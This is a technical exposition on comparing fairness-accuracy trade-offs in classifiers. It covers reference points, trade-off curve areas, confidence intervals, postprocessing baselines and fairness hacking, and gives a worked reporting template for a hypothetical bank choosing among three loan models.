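The winner changes because moving the reference point adds a strip to each method's area. Lowering the reference accuracy adds a strip whose height depends on the method's smallest gap, which helps F because its smallest gap is 0.02 and E's is 0.06. Raising the reference gap adds a strip whose width depends on the method's highest accuracy, which helps E. With a distant reference point, the area depends mostly on the two ends of the curve, which may be classifiers that nobody would use.

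The last row follows the rule in *FairRF* (2026), which compares search methods for fair classifiers. The rule takes the worst value that any method reached on each score and puts the reference point 0.5 beyond it. For E and F, the worst values are an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.10. The methods tie when the reference point is set at those values, so F wins only because of the added margin. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) explicitly chooses a reference point that favours fairness, on the grounds that fairness is harder to optimise. A researcher without such a preference could use limits with a practical meaning, such as the accuracy of always predicting the more common label and the largest gap that the organisation would accept, and then check whether nearby limits give the same winner.

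Another summary is the distance from a classifier to an ideal point with no gap and the best accuracy a*:

distance = √((a* − a)² + u²).

If the ideal accuracy is 1, E's best classifier is 0.172 from the ideal point and F's is 0.179, so E ranks higher. If the ideal is 0.86, the highest accuracy either method achieved, the distances are 0.072 and 0.063, so F ranks higher. Han and colleagues prove more generally that when two classifiers are at the same distance, moving the ideal point towards perfect accuracy favours the more accurate one. They also advise putting the accuracy and fairness scores on comparable scales first, because otherwise the score with the larger spread determines the result.

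The distance describes one classifier, so someone must first pick a classifier from each curve. Han and colleagues tested how much that choice matters, using biographies labelled with 28 professions and four groups formed by crossing gender with the wealth of a person's home country. They compared four methods. INLP repeatedly removes from the text's numerical representation the directions that reveal a person's group. The other three (ADV, DADV and A-ADV) train the model against adversaries, which are networks that try to guess the group. The researchers picked models on validation data by seven rules and measured their distance to the ideal point on test data, in hundredths:

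| Rule for picking the model | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 |
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness within 5 points of accuracy | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
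| Highest fairness within 10 points of accuracy | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each method is best under at least one rule. The fifth row also shows that the fairest model on a curve can be of little use. The fairest INLP model was perfectly fair on the test set but only 29.8% accurate. Professors make up 29.9% of the training biographies, so a classifier that labeled everyone a professor would have done about as well.

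Han and colleagues propose comparing methods by the area under the whole trade-off curve, which avoids picking a model. Moving the ideal point adds the same amount to every method's area, so it does not change the ranking, but changing the range still does. They also offer a partial version that covers only acceptable levels of accuracy or fairness. Raising the lower limit on accuracy from 0.50 to 0.78 would favour E over F, for the same reason as in the hypervolume table. The partial area is more useful because it leaves out the classifiers that label everyone a professor, but the researcher should fix the range in advance.

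On the biographies, DADV had the largest area (44.5), followed by A-ADV (44.0), ADV (43.6) and INLP (39.8). Han and colleagues conclude that DADV is slightly better than A-ADV, but they give no interval for the half-point lead. The A-ADV models with the smallest distance had standard deviations of 4.9 points in accuracy and 7.7 in fairness, so the order of the top two is doubtful.

Areas also depend on whether the researcher joins the points by steps or by straight lines. Any point on a straight line between two classifiers is attainable in principle by choosing between them at random for each person. The resulting accuracy is the average of the two accuracies, and the gap is at most the average of the two gaps. Steps are the safer choice because few banks would want to tell a customer that their decision rule was chosen at random.

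None of these numbers means much unless readers know how the researcher computed the fairness score. Han and colleagues ask for:

- the size of each group and how common each label is in it
- the base metric
- whether the comparison uses the scores themselves, gaps or ratios
- how the researcher combined the groups, and why
- how the researcher combined the labels if there are more than two, and why

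They also recommend publishing a confusion matrix for every group. For the biographies, this takes about 3,000 numbers, from which readers can calculate most other measures.

### Intervals for the curve

For two methods, the simplest interval comes from the paired bootstrap. At each of a few accuracy levels, the researcher uses the validation set to choose each method's fairest classifier among those that reach that level. The researcher then resamples the people in the test set and compares the two classifiers on each resample. The pairs must stay fixed, because choosing new ones in each resample would again favor classifiers that look fair by chance.

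Taufiq and colleagues build intervals for something more ambitious, the smallest gap that any model of a given type could achieve at each accuracy. To avoid training dozens of networks, they train one that takes the trade-off setting as an extra input. The training loss is

prediction loss + λ × unfairness loss,

where λ is the trade-off setting. Training draws a new λ again and again, so the network learns to respond to all of them. Afterwards, the researcher traces the curve by feeding in different values. In their experiments, this took about 105 minutes, compared with 40 runs of roughly 100 minutes for most other methods. The saving has a price. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, cite earlier findings that such a network typically has to be about twice as wide to match separately trained ones, which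 makes every prediction more expensive.

The upper edge of the interval needs no assumption about how good the network is. If the data show with 95% confidence that some classifier has an accuracy of at least 0.83 and a gap of at most 0.08, then the smallest achievable gap at an accuracy of 0.83 cannot be more than 0.08. One way to get the accuracy bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size and extends

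√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

either side of the measured accuracy, where α is the chance of missing the true value. With 1,000 people and α = 0.05, that is 4.3 points, compared with 2.3 for the usual interval around A's accuracy. Taufiq and colleagues also use narrower intervals, including the bootstrap.

The lower edge is harder, because a better model might exist that nobody has trained. Taufiq and colleagues train two more networks separately, and if either beats the first one, they lower the edge until it covers both. This changed only 2 of the 12 curves. The check is reasonable, but training two extra networks cannot rule out a much better method.

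In the COMPAS example, where the same model looked worse on a second test sample, both of its curves fell inside the intervals. The curve of a deliberately undertrained model lay above the intervals, so they distinguished a poorly trained model from an unlucky test sample. However, the guarantee applies to only one accuracy level at a time. A claim about the whole curve needs wider intervals, as does a claim about many subgroups.

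Taufiq and colleagues then counted how often other methods' results lay above the intervals, across several datasets and fairness measures. The share was 45% for adversarial training, 21% for a method called reductions and 3% for one based on kernel density estimates. None of their own network's results lay above the intervals, but this is weak evidence for the network because they built the intervals around it. These figures, like the areas for the biographies, rank methods from about 2018 to 2022, so they are useful now as examples of how to compare methods but are a poor guide to choosing one.

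### Inference for the population frontier

Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, estimate the frontier of all possible decision rules rather than that of particular training methods. They consider two groups and plot each rule as a pair of group errors. They use the three-quantity definition of dominance, which compares rules on both errors and the difference between them.

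The set of achievable pairs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex set is fully described by how far it reaches in each direction. To find its reach in one direction, the researcher weights each group's error and gives every person the decision with the best weighted result, using estimates of the loss from each decision. Averaging over people gives one point on the boundary, and repeating this for every direction gives the whole boundary. Liu and Molinari prove that the estimated boundary approaches the true one as the sample grows, and they derive the distribution of the estimation error.

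Researchers can then test whether an existing algorithm is on the population frontier. If its pair of group errors lies strictly inside the set, some other rule lowers both groups' errors by the same small amount and leaves their difference unchanged. A claimant in a discrimination case could use such a result as evidence that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Researchers can use the same approach to test whether leaving out an input, such as group membership, is optimal, and to estimate how far an algorithm is from the fairest point on the frontier.

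The theory assumes that the inputs vary smoothly. When some are categories, Liu and Molinari suggest adding a little random noise to them. The test also compares an algorithm with all possible rules, including ones too complicated or opaque for a bank to use, so a rejected algorithm may still be the best one the bank could realistically adopt.

### How limited training data shifts errors between groups

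Unlike test noise, which affects only the measurements, limited training data changes the model itself. Fallah and colleagues show that it can move the two groups' errors in opposite directions. They study linear regression with one model for both groups. The designer weights the first group's error by λ and the second's by 1 − λ, and wants the model that minimises the weighted total.

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the best slope for predicting an outcome is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, the groups are otherwise alike, and both have a weight of one half. The ideal common slope is 0.5. Apart from unavoidable noise, each group's squared error is then 0.25. Now suppose that limited data produce a slope of 0.6:

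| Slope | First group's error | Second group's error | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The average rises by only 0.01, while the gap grows from zero to 0.20. The ideal slope minimises the average, so small changes in the slope hardly affect the average. That slope doesn't minimise either group's own error, so each group's error changes much faster. In general, as the training set grows, the loss in the weighted total shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the shift between groups shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as much data cuts the first to a quarter and the second only to half.

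This may be one reason why repeated training often changes fairness more than accuracy, although the result is about which people are in the training data, and random seeds are a different source of variation. Fallah and colleagues find the same mechanism in logistic regression, a standard classification method, but have not shown it for neural networks.

The theory also says whom to sample for training. If the designer already knows how the inputs are distributed in each group, as a lender with many application files but few repayment records might, the best ratio in a simple case is

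n₁/n₂ = λσ₁ρ₁ / ((1 − λ)σ₂ρ₂),

where n is the number of training examples from a group, σ is the noise in its outcomes and ρ is the spread of its inputs. With equal weights and equal noise, a group whose inputs are spread twice as widely should supply twice as many examples.

If the designer has to learn the distribution of inputs from the same data, there is a second source of error, which grows with the square of the difference between the groups' best models. Equal samples minimise this error when the inputs have similarly light tails. In simulations, the best share for the first group moved from near λ towards one half as the groups became less alike. The case for equal training samples is therefore stronger when the groups differ more, even if the designer cares more about one of them.

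Error can rise by different amounts in two groups even when their samples are the same size. In a simulation with 30 examples from each group, error rose more in the second group, whose inputs were more widely spread. When the samples were unequal but the spread was equal, the two errors rose by about the same amount. Fallah and colleagues also found that estimation error moves the results of extreme trade-off settings towards the middle of the frontier, so a sweep of those settings may cover a narrower range than expected.

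Their last bound covers the whole frontier at once. The largest distance between the intended and actual pairs of group errors shrinks with the square root of each group's training sample size, so a shortage of data in one group limits the accuracy of the entire curve. The bound still holds if the designer chooses λ after looking at all the fitted models.

### Separating training variation from test noise

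Accuracy and fairness can vary by very different amounts across repeated runs. When Han and colleagues picked ADV models for accuracy in *Fair Enough*, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for accuracy and 1.7 for fairness. When they picked for fairness, the standard deviation of accuracy was 16.5 points. Across the 50 networks that Ganesh and colleagues trained, accuracy varied less than fairness, as in the first case. A single run per setting can therefore place a method almost anywhere along the fairness axis.

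Some of this spread is test noise, because classifiers from different seeds make different mistakes on the same people. To separate the two, the researcher can train a method with, say, ten seeds, score all ten classifiers on one test set, and run a paired bootstrap. In each resample, the researcher notes how much each classifier's score changes from its original value and computes the variance of those ten changes. Then

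training variance = observed variance between runs − average variance of the changes.

If the ten gaps have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the training variance is 6.25 − 2.25 = 4, so the standard deviation from training is 2 points. The calculation is most reliable for one subgroup's score or the gap between two subgroups, because near-ties among many subgroups make the bootstrap less reliable.

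With ten seeds, training variation contributes 2/√10, or about 0.6 points, to the standard error of the method's average gap. More seeds would reduce this contribution, but only more people in the test set would reduce any test noise that affects all ten runs alike.

Many studies repeatedly split the whole dataset into training and test data. Each new split changes both sets, so the resulting spread mixes variation from training with variation from testing. Keeping one test set fixed and drawing different training sets from the remaining data avoids this. Those training sets will overlap, so their spread will usually understate how much a completely new dataset would change the result.

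### Separate thresholds as a baseline

A fairness method has to beat the simplest alternative, which is to train the most accurate model and then give each group its own decision threshold. Researchers call this postprocessing. Preprocessing changes the training data, and inprocessing changes the training procedure. Many papers have reported improvements over postprocessing, but Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors explain much of the apparent progress.

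First, researchers usually required postprocessing to equalise the groups' error rates exactly, but allowed a gap for the method they compared it with. That method then looked more accurate partly because it was less fair. Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of postprocessing that allows a chosen gap, so the two methods can be compared at the same gap.

The second error was to compare methods that started from different underlying models. Suppose a fairness method reaches an accuracy of 0.81 with a gap of 0.03, and postprocessing an ordinary model gives 0.80 with the same gap. The fairness method may have learned better scores. To check, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" its model, resetting each group's threshold to maximize accuracy regardless of fairness. If the unprocessed model reaches 0.84 and the ordinary one only 0.83, the fairness method started from a better model. The right comparison is then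 between the method's own result and the result of postprocessing its unprocessed model.

Their main experiment used five prediction tasks from American census surveys, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each and up to four racial groups. For each task, they trained 1,000 models and unprocessed all of them on the validation set. They kept the most accurate one, ignoring fairness, and postprocessed it to meet a series of limits on the equalized odds gap, spaced 0.01 apart. On the test set, this one model matched or dominated all 1,000 originals. The full study, which included other settings and a survey of medical spending, covered 11,000 models.

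The design makes the result more convincing because the 1,000 competing models had 1,000 chances to score well on the test set by luck, while Cruz and Hardt had fixed the postprocessed curve on validation data. The result is also expected in theory if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, because separate thresholds for each group are then close to the best possible way of equalising error rates. Methods such as gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, probably produce such scores on census tables.

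Cruz and Hardt's results may not hold for images or text, which they did not test. Taufiq and colleagues compared methods using neural networks and included both kinds of data. In their comparison, a different postprocessing method had 35% of its results above the intervals. Sakata and Fukuchi also argue that postprocessing often loses more accuracy than necessary, and they cite a proof that it cannot always be optimal under equalized odds. They keep the separate thresholds but train the model so that people's features lie closer to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. In their experiments, this beat ordinary postprocessing and did about as well as inprocessing or better.

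The two findings can both be right, because Sakata and Fukuchi measured demographic parity between two groups, while Cruz and Hardt measured equalized odds between up to four. Cruz and Hardt also applied postprocessing to the most accurate of 1,000 models. Beating postprocessing of one lightly tuned network therefore doesn't show that a new method beats their baseline.

The baseline is not legal in some places because separate thresholds use group membership in each decision. Fallah and colleagues note that American lending law is commonly read as ruling out different models for different groups, and that employment law discourages them. A study for a lender should therefore compare methods that apply one rule to everyone, and may include postprocessing to show how much that restriction worsens the tradeoff between accuracy and fairness.

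### Whether the curve shows what is achievable

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, examined earlier attempts to draw the best achievable curve by postprocessing a trained model. On standard datasets, several methods' curves exceeded these supposed limits. They proved that one of these approaches sets its limit too low under mild conditions, because it changes some predictions at random, and adding adjustable thresholds gives higher accuracy at the same fairness.

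Their replacement uses four numbers, the true-positive and true-negative rates of two groups. For each permitted gap, it finds the rates that maximize overall accuracy, without letting overall accuracy or either group's accuracy exceed what ordinary training achieved. For equalized odds, the curve was almost flat on all three datasets shown. Chai and colleagues conclude that accuracy and equal error rates do not inherently conflict.

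That conclusion goes further than the calculation allows. Suppose 80% of younger and 60% of older applicants would repay, and ordinary training gives accuracies of 0.88 and 0.82, like C's. A true-positive rate of 0.94 and a true-negative rate of 0.64 in both groups produce exactly these accuracies:

younger: 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.88
older: 0.6 × 0.94 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.82.

Under this method, perfect equalized odds would therefore appear to require no loss of accuracy. But the calculation doesn't check whether any classifier can reach those rates using the recorded data. Some pair of rates will often satisfy both accuracy limits, so a flat curve is partly a result of the arithmetic.

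The curve is better read as a ceiling showing what the accuracy limits do not rule out. This ceiling depends on the assumption that fairness methods never beat ordinary training on accuracy, but Cruz and Hardt saw some do so on test data. The best achievable curve is probably between the ceiling and a method's measured curve, which shows what has already been achieved, give or take noise. When the measured curve is far from the ceiling, a researcher cannot tell whether the method is close to the limit or whether a much better one remains to be found.

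## What to report, with a worked report

A reader who sees only a finished frontier cannot check the choices behind it. An evaluator should therefore publish twelve items alongside the chart:

| Item | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Unfairness measure, decision threshold and the reason for both | A classifier is fair, when it only looks fair on the measure that suits it best |
| Primary partition and the date the evaluator chose it | A classifier treats groups equally, when someone picked the groups after seeing the scores |
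| Other partitions, measures and preprocessing tried | The ranking holds however people are grouped |
| People and positive labels in each cell | A score from 12 people is as reliable as one from 1,200 |
| Exclusions and merged groups | The results cover everyone |
| Score in each cell, with an interval | The cell with the lowest score is truly the worst served |
| Paired differences between classifiers, with intervals | Two classifiers are tied because their separate intervals overlap |
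| Minimum detectable differences | There is no gap because the test found none |
| Frontier under each partition | A classifier on one frontier is on all of them |
| Number of candidates compared | The winner is better, when it may be the luckiest of many |
| Random seeds and data splits | A training method is fairer because one run of it was |
| Predictions with group labels, where privacy allows | A result is right because nobody has found an error in it |

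The evaluator should settle the first two items before testing. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on surveys that replace human respondents with simulated ones, recommends choosing subgroups based on the decision at stake, not the data. It also warns that a subgroup of thirty people cannot support a strong claim in either direction.

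The threshold is on the list because changing it can change the fairness result for the same model. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that giving each group the threshold that maximises its accuracy makes a face-recognition system look fairer than using one shared threshold does.

### The template filled in for A, B and C

Suppose a bank is choosing between A, B and C to predict who will repay a small loan. It tests them on 1,000 people from each cell, and every measured score happens to equal the true one. These are its entries for the items that need only words:

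| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, with one threshold for everyone. Wrong refusals and wrong approvals do similar harm, and the bank has enough money for every qualified applicant. |
| Primary partition | Sex crossed with age. The bank chose it before testing, because older women had complained about its previous system. |
| Alternatives tried | Sex alone and age alone, and the gap instead of worst-group accuracy. |
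| Exclusions and merges | No merged groups. The test includes only past borrowers, because the bank cannot know whether people it rejected would have repaid. |
| Candidates | Three, all named before testing. |
| Seeds and splits | One training run per classifier and one fixed test set. The results are about these three classifiers, not their training methods. |

The entry on exclusions matters even though the bank dropped nobody from the test. Pfohl and colleagues warn that biased selection into the data can make subgroup scores invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked. The bank's scores may not hold for the kinds of applicant it used to reject.

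The next table gives each cell's accuracy with a 95% Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. With 1,000 people, this is almost the same as the usual interval, but it works better in small cells. For 10 right answers out of 10, it runs from 0.72 to 1 instead of having no width.

| Cell | People | Repaid | A | B | C |
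|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 1,000 | 800 | 0.92 (0.902–0.935) | 0.83 (0.805–0.852) | 0.88 (0.858–0.899) |
| Older women | 1,000 | 600 | 0.76 (0.733–0.785) | 0.83 (0.805–0.852) | 0.82 (0.795–0.843) |
| Younger men | 1,000 | 800 | 0.76 (0.733–0.785) | 0.83 (0.805–0.852) | 0.88 (0.858–0.899) |
| Older men | 1,000 | 600 | 0.92 (0.902–0.935) | 0.83 (0.805–0.852) | 0.82 (0.795–0.843) |
| Everyone | 4,000 | 2,800 | 0.84 (0.828–0.851) | 0.83 (0.818–0.841) | 0.85 (0.839–0.861) |

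Older women are in the lowest-scoring cell for both A and C (tied with one other cell in each case), and the bank had named them in advance. It therefore compares the classifiers on older women and on everyone. The invented example does not specify which people each classifier gets right, so these standard errors are unpaired:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
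|---|---|---|---|
| C over B, everyone | 0.02 | 0.008 | 2.4 |
| C over A, everyone | 0.01 | 0.008 | 1.2 |
| A over B, everyone | 0.01 | 0.008 | 1.2 |
| B over A, older women | 0.07 | 0.018 | 3.9 |
| C over A, older women | 0.06 | 0.018 | 3.3 |
| B over C, older women | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.6 |

The minimum detectable difference is 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.023 for everyone and 0.05 for older women.

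C's overall lead over B is the least secure of the three significant results, with a p-value of about 0.015. It is significant under Holm's method if the bank corrects for the three overall comparisons alone (threshold 0.0167), but not if it corrects for all six comparisons together (0.0125). A real bank would have the predictions and could run a paired test. If one model were right and the other wrong for 10% of people, C's overall lead would be 4.0 standard errors, but B's lead for older women would still be only 1.0.

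The last table shows the frontiers:

| Partition | Frontier by worst-group accuracy | Frontier by gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and age (primary) | B and C | B and C |
| Sex | C | C |
| Age | A and C | A and C |

B's place on the primary frontier is uncertain. If B and C make their mistakes independently, B stays on the frontier in only a little over 60% of resamples.

### What the bank may conclude

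The bank may write:

> C was more accurate than B overall, and more accurate than A for older women. We could not tell whether B or C is more accurate for older women, and our test would often miss a difference smaller than 0.05.

The report should not call B the fairest classifier just because B's worst cell scores 0.83 and C's scores 0.82. It also should not say that B and C serve older women equally well, because the 95% interval for B's lead runs from −0.023 to 0.043, which leaves room for a difference in either direction.

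The U.S. Census Bureau has a similar rule for its own publications. A direct comparison that is not statistically significant must come with a statement saying so, such as "insufficient evidence to conclude that the actual change is different from zero".

The choice of measure affects which claims the bank can make. C is 6 points more accurate for younger people than for older people, while B is equally accurate for both. These gaps differ by about 3.7 standard errors, so the bank could say that B's accuracy varies less by age, provided it had planned that comparison. It should add that this is partly because B is 5 points less accurate than C for younger people.

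Some definitions of fairness make a claim of equality easier to support with less data. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) calls a system statistically equitable if every group's false-negative rate is within a margin of the overall rate. The margin comes from bootstrapping the largest deviation in any group. One system had an overall rate of 15.8% and a margin of 5.5 points, so a group with a rate of 21% could still pass. The margin depends mainly on the number of people in each subgroup, so a smaller test would usually let larger differences pass. A reader needs the margin and the group sizes to interpret the result.

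### How selective reporting makes a model look fair

If three vendors were selling A, B and C, each could truthfully advertise the highest worst-group accuracy by choosing which subgroup split to report, without changing its model. C's vendor would report results by sex, where C's worst-group accuracy is 0.85. A's vendor would report them by age, where A scores 0.84, and B's would report the crossed cells, where B scores 0.83.

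A vendor can also choose among measures. For example, a classifier that labels everyone healthy has an equalized odds difference of zero. In preprocessing, the vendor can also drop a small group, merge it with a larger one or test in only one city.

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) calls this fairness hacking and measures how large its effect can be. Its method, multiverse analysis, comes from psychology, where researchers use it to check whether a finding depends on how the data was prepared. The analyst lists every choice that had a reasonable alternative, runs every combination and publishes all the results.

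They used American census data to predict who has public health insurance, and measured the equalized odds difference between racial groups. Nine design choices, such as the type of model, the decision threshold and whether to put ages into bands, gave 61,440 combinations. The researchers then scored every resulting model in 28 ways, by combining three evaluation choices:

- compare all the racial groups, or only the largest group with everyone else
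- keep or leave out certain groups, such as the smallest
- use the whole test set or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens

This produced 1,720,320 fairness scores. The measure runs from 0 (no difference) to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.80% the scores ranged from 0 to 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when the researchers compared all groups on the full test set, but 0 under another evaluation.

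Small groups probably explain much of this spread. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and the two smallest together about 0.33%. In groups that small, a few people can move a true-positive rate from 0 to 1. The 28 evaluations also measure different things, since a model could be fair in San Francisco and unfair in the rest of California. A single fairness score therefore means little without the counts, the exclusions and the choice of groups.

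How Simson and colleagues balanced the training and test sets, for instance by race or by insurance status, explained more of the variation in fairness than any other design choice. It accounted for 37.5% of the variance on its own and another 31.3% in combination with the decision threshold. Each way of balancing the sets produced a different test set, so these figures may partly reflect which members of the tiny groups ended up in the test set. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with five random seeds, but they studied only one prediction task and do not claim that the same choices matter most elsewhere.

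A full multiverse analysis takes a lot of computation, but smaller versions can still be useful. When Simson and colleagues analysed a random 1% of their combinations, their estimates of each choice's importance had a correlation of 0.996 with the full results. The rank correlation was only 0.53, so a small sample finds the choices that matter most but does not reliably order the minor ones. Varying only the evaluation takes even less computation because it requires no retraining. The bank's frontier table does this with three partitions and two measures.

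A dishonest vendor can still leave an unfavourable partition off the list, so the method works better if a regulator or customer writes the list or can add to it. Simson and colleagues also warn against using the results to find the combination with the best fairness score, which would make the method a tool for fairness hacking.

### What three official rules require

*TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) is a guideline for researchers who publish clinical prediction models. ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024) is an international standard that covers biometric systems such as face recognition. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) published its rule on automated hiring tools in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

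| | TRIPOD+AI | ISO/IEC 19795-10 | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Key groups, such as sex and ethnicity | Groups that the tester names in a plan | Sex, race and ethnicity, and the two crossed |
| Size | A justification of the study's size, and the number of people and outcome events in each analysis | A target sample size and target error rates, set before testing | The number of people in each category, with no minimum |
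| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | The plan should give the expected uncertainty | No intervals |

TRIPOD+AI comes closest to the template on results. Under it, researchers should explain any merged categories in the model's inputs, the criteria for calling one model better than another, and any notable departure from the study's protocol. If they say data are available on reasonable request, they should specify the conditions. But the sample-size item applies to the study as a whole, so a study could satisfy it with 5,000 patients and still have only six Hispanic women over 80. The confidence interval would reveal the problem only if the researchers counted those women as a key subgroup.

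The ISO/IEC standard is the strongest of the three on planning. Before testing, the tester must write down the groups, the performance measures, the size of difference that matters and the target rates of false alarms and missed differences. The tester needs these numbers for the sample-size formulas. Testers should not guess someone's gender or ethnicity from the photograph the system is matching, because a distorted image could affect both the guess and the match. The standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide what level of difference is acceptable. ISO/IEC has listed it for revision since January 2025.

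ISO/IEC 19795-1, a related standard, calls for biometric testers to state the uncertainty of their results, but *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) lists representative studies of face and voice recognition and finds that they usually give no uncertainty interval.

Of the three rules, only New York's specifies the crossed groups. Auditors may leave a category that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratio calculations, which divide each category's selection rate by the highest category's rate. They must still publish the number of people in the excluded category and its selection rate, and justify leaving it out.

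The rule's own examples show why a percentage is a poor cut-off. In one, a vendor supplied records of 2,571 applicants from several employers, and 17 were Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of them, or 41.2%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.789. No other ratio in the example is below four-fifths, yet the auditor could leave this one out because the group makes up only 0.7% of the data. But the ratio is also very uncertain. The Wilson interval for the selection rate runs from 22% to 64%, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

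The other example has only 168 applicants. Four of them are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, who make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor must calculate their ratio. Three of the four scored above the median, a rate of 75% that ties for the highest in the table. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic or Latino men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75, making them appear disadvantaged.

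The rule also lets an employer use test data when its past records are insufficient for a "statistically significant bias audit". It does not define that phrase, and statistical significance applies to a difference, not to an audit. A clearer rule would require a minimum detectable difference and an interval for each ratio.

### Software that produces the tables

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a free toolbox that automates part of this work. The toolbox uses predictions, true labels and facts about each person, without access to the model. It scores crossed subgroups above a chosen minimum size, calculates Wilson or bootstrap intervals and corrects for multiple tests with Holm's method. According to Sutariya and Petersen, two better-known fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, do not provide statistical tests.

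The chest X-ray example shows why a report should state the measure and the threshold. At a shared threshold, the model's true-negative rate for "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, but its AUC did not. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but the same threshold produced a different balance of errors.

An evaluator should check which groups *meval* compares. To limit the number of tests, the toolbox compares each crossed subgroup with people who differ on every attribute that defines it, so it would compare older women with younger men. Model A scores 0.76 on both groups, and 0.92 on both younger women and older men, so neither comparison would find a difference. The separate subgroup scores would still show the pattern, but a reader who looked only at the significance tests would miss it.

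In their study of chest X-rays, Bissoto and colleagues instead compared each subgroup with everyone else. For A, that would mean comparing 0.76 for older women with an average of 0.87 for the other three cells. With 1,000 people per cell, this comparison would easily detect the difference.

The tests in *meval* compare one model's results across subgroups. To compare models A, B and C with each other, the evaluator still needs a paired bootstrap.

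### Privacy, length and readers who want one number

Small cells create a conflict between openness and privacy. If a cell contains one person, a table of predictions and true labels reveals whether that person repaid a loan. Even without a name, a neighbour or colleague may recognise the person by their age, sex and race. American law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything from which an individual's data can be identified, as Buttle notes in *Differential Privacy and Census Data*.

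The bank can often publish counts instead of individual records. For each cell and true label, it can count how many people fall into each of the eight combinations of right and wrong answers from A, B and C. With four cells and two labels, that makes 64 counts. A reader could use them to recalculate every accuracy and true-positive rate, regroup people by sex or age, and rerun the paired bootstrap.

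Reporting counts does not protect very small cells. Leaving one blank may not protect it either, because a reader can subtract the published cells from the total. The bank could merge small cells in the public table, say that it has done so, and give the full table to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

Length is a smaller problem, since the bank's report takes about two pages and a comparison of 50 classifiers could put most of its cell scores in an appendix. The main text should still include the primary partition, the size of the smallest cell, the minimum detectable difference and the number of candidates, because a reader who doesn't know these could easily misread the result.

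Some readers, such as a manager choosing a system or a regulator setting a limit, need a single number. But McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) show in *Fairness Theatre* that a summary measure can improve while errors for one group stay the same or increase. They tested six ways of adjusting a system that predicts which students will complete their courses, using 168,550 student records from an Ontario college. The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them used group size to decide who was disadvantaged, and so favoured groups that were already doing well.

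For a reader who wants one number, the bank could give the worst-group accuracy of its proposed classifier, with the cell and the interval, as in "C, 0.82 for older women and older men (95% interval in each cell 0.795 to 0.843)". A manager can see from this who is served worst and roughly how well, and a regulator can compare it with a minimum standard. If the standard were 0.80, C's measured score would pass, but its true accuracy for older women might still be below the standard, since the interval extends down to 0.795.
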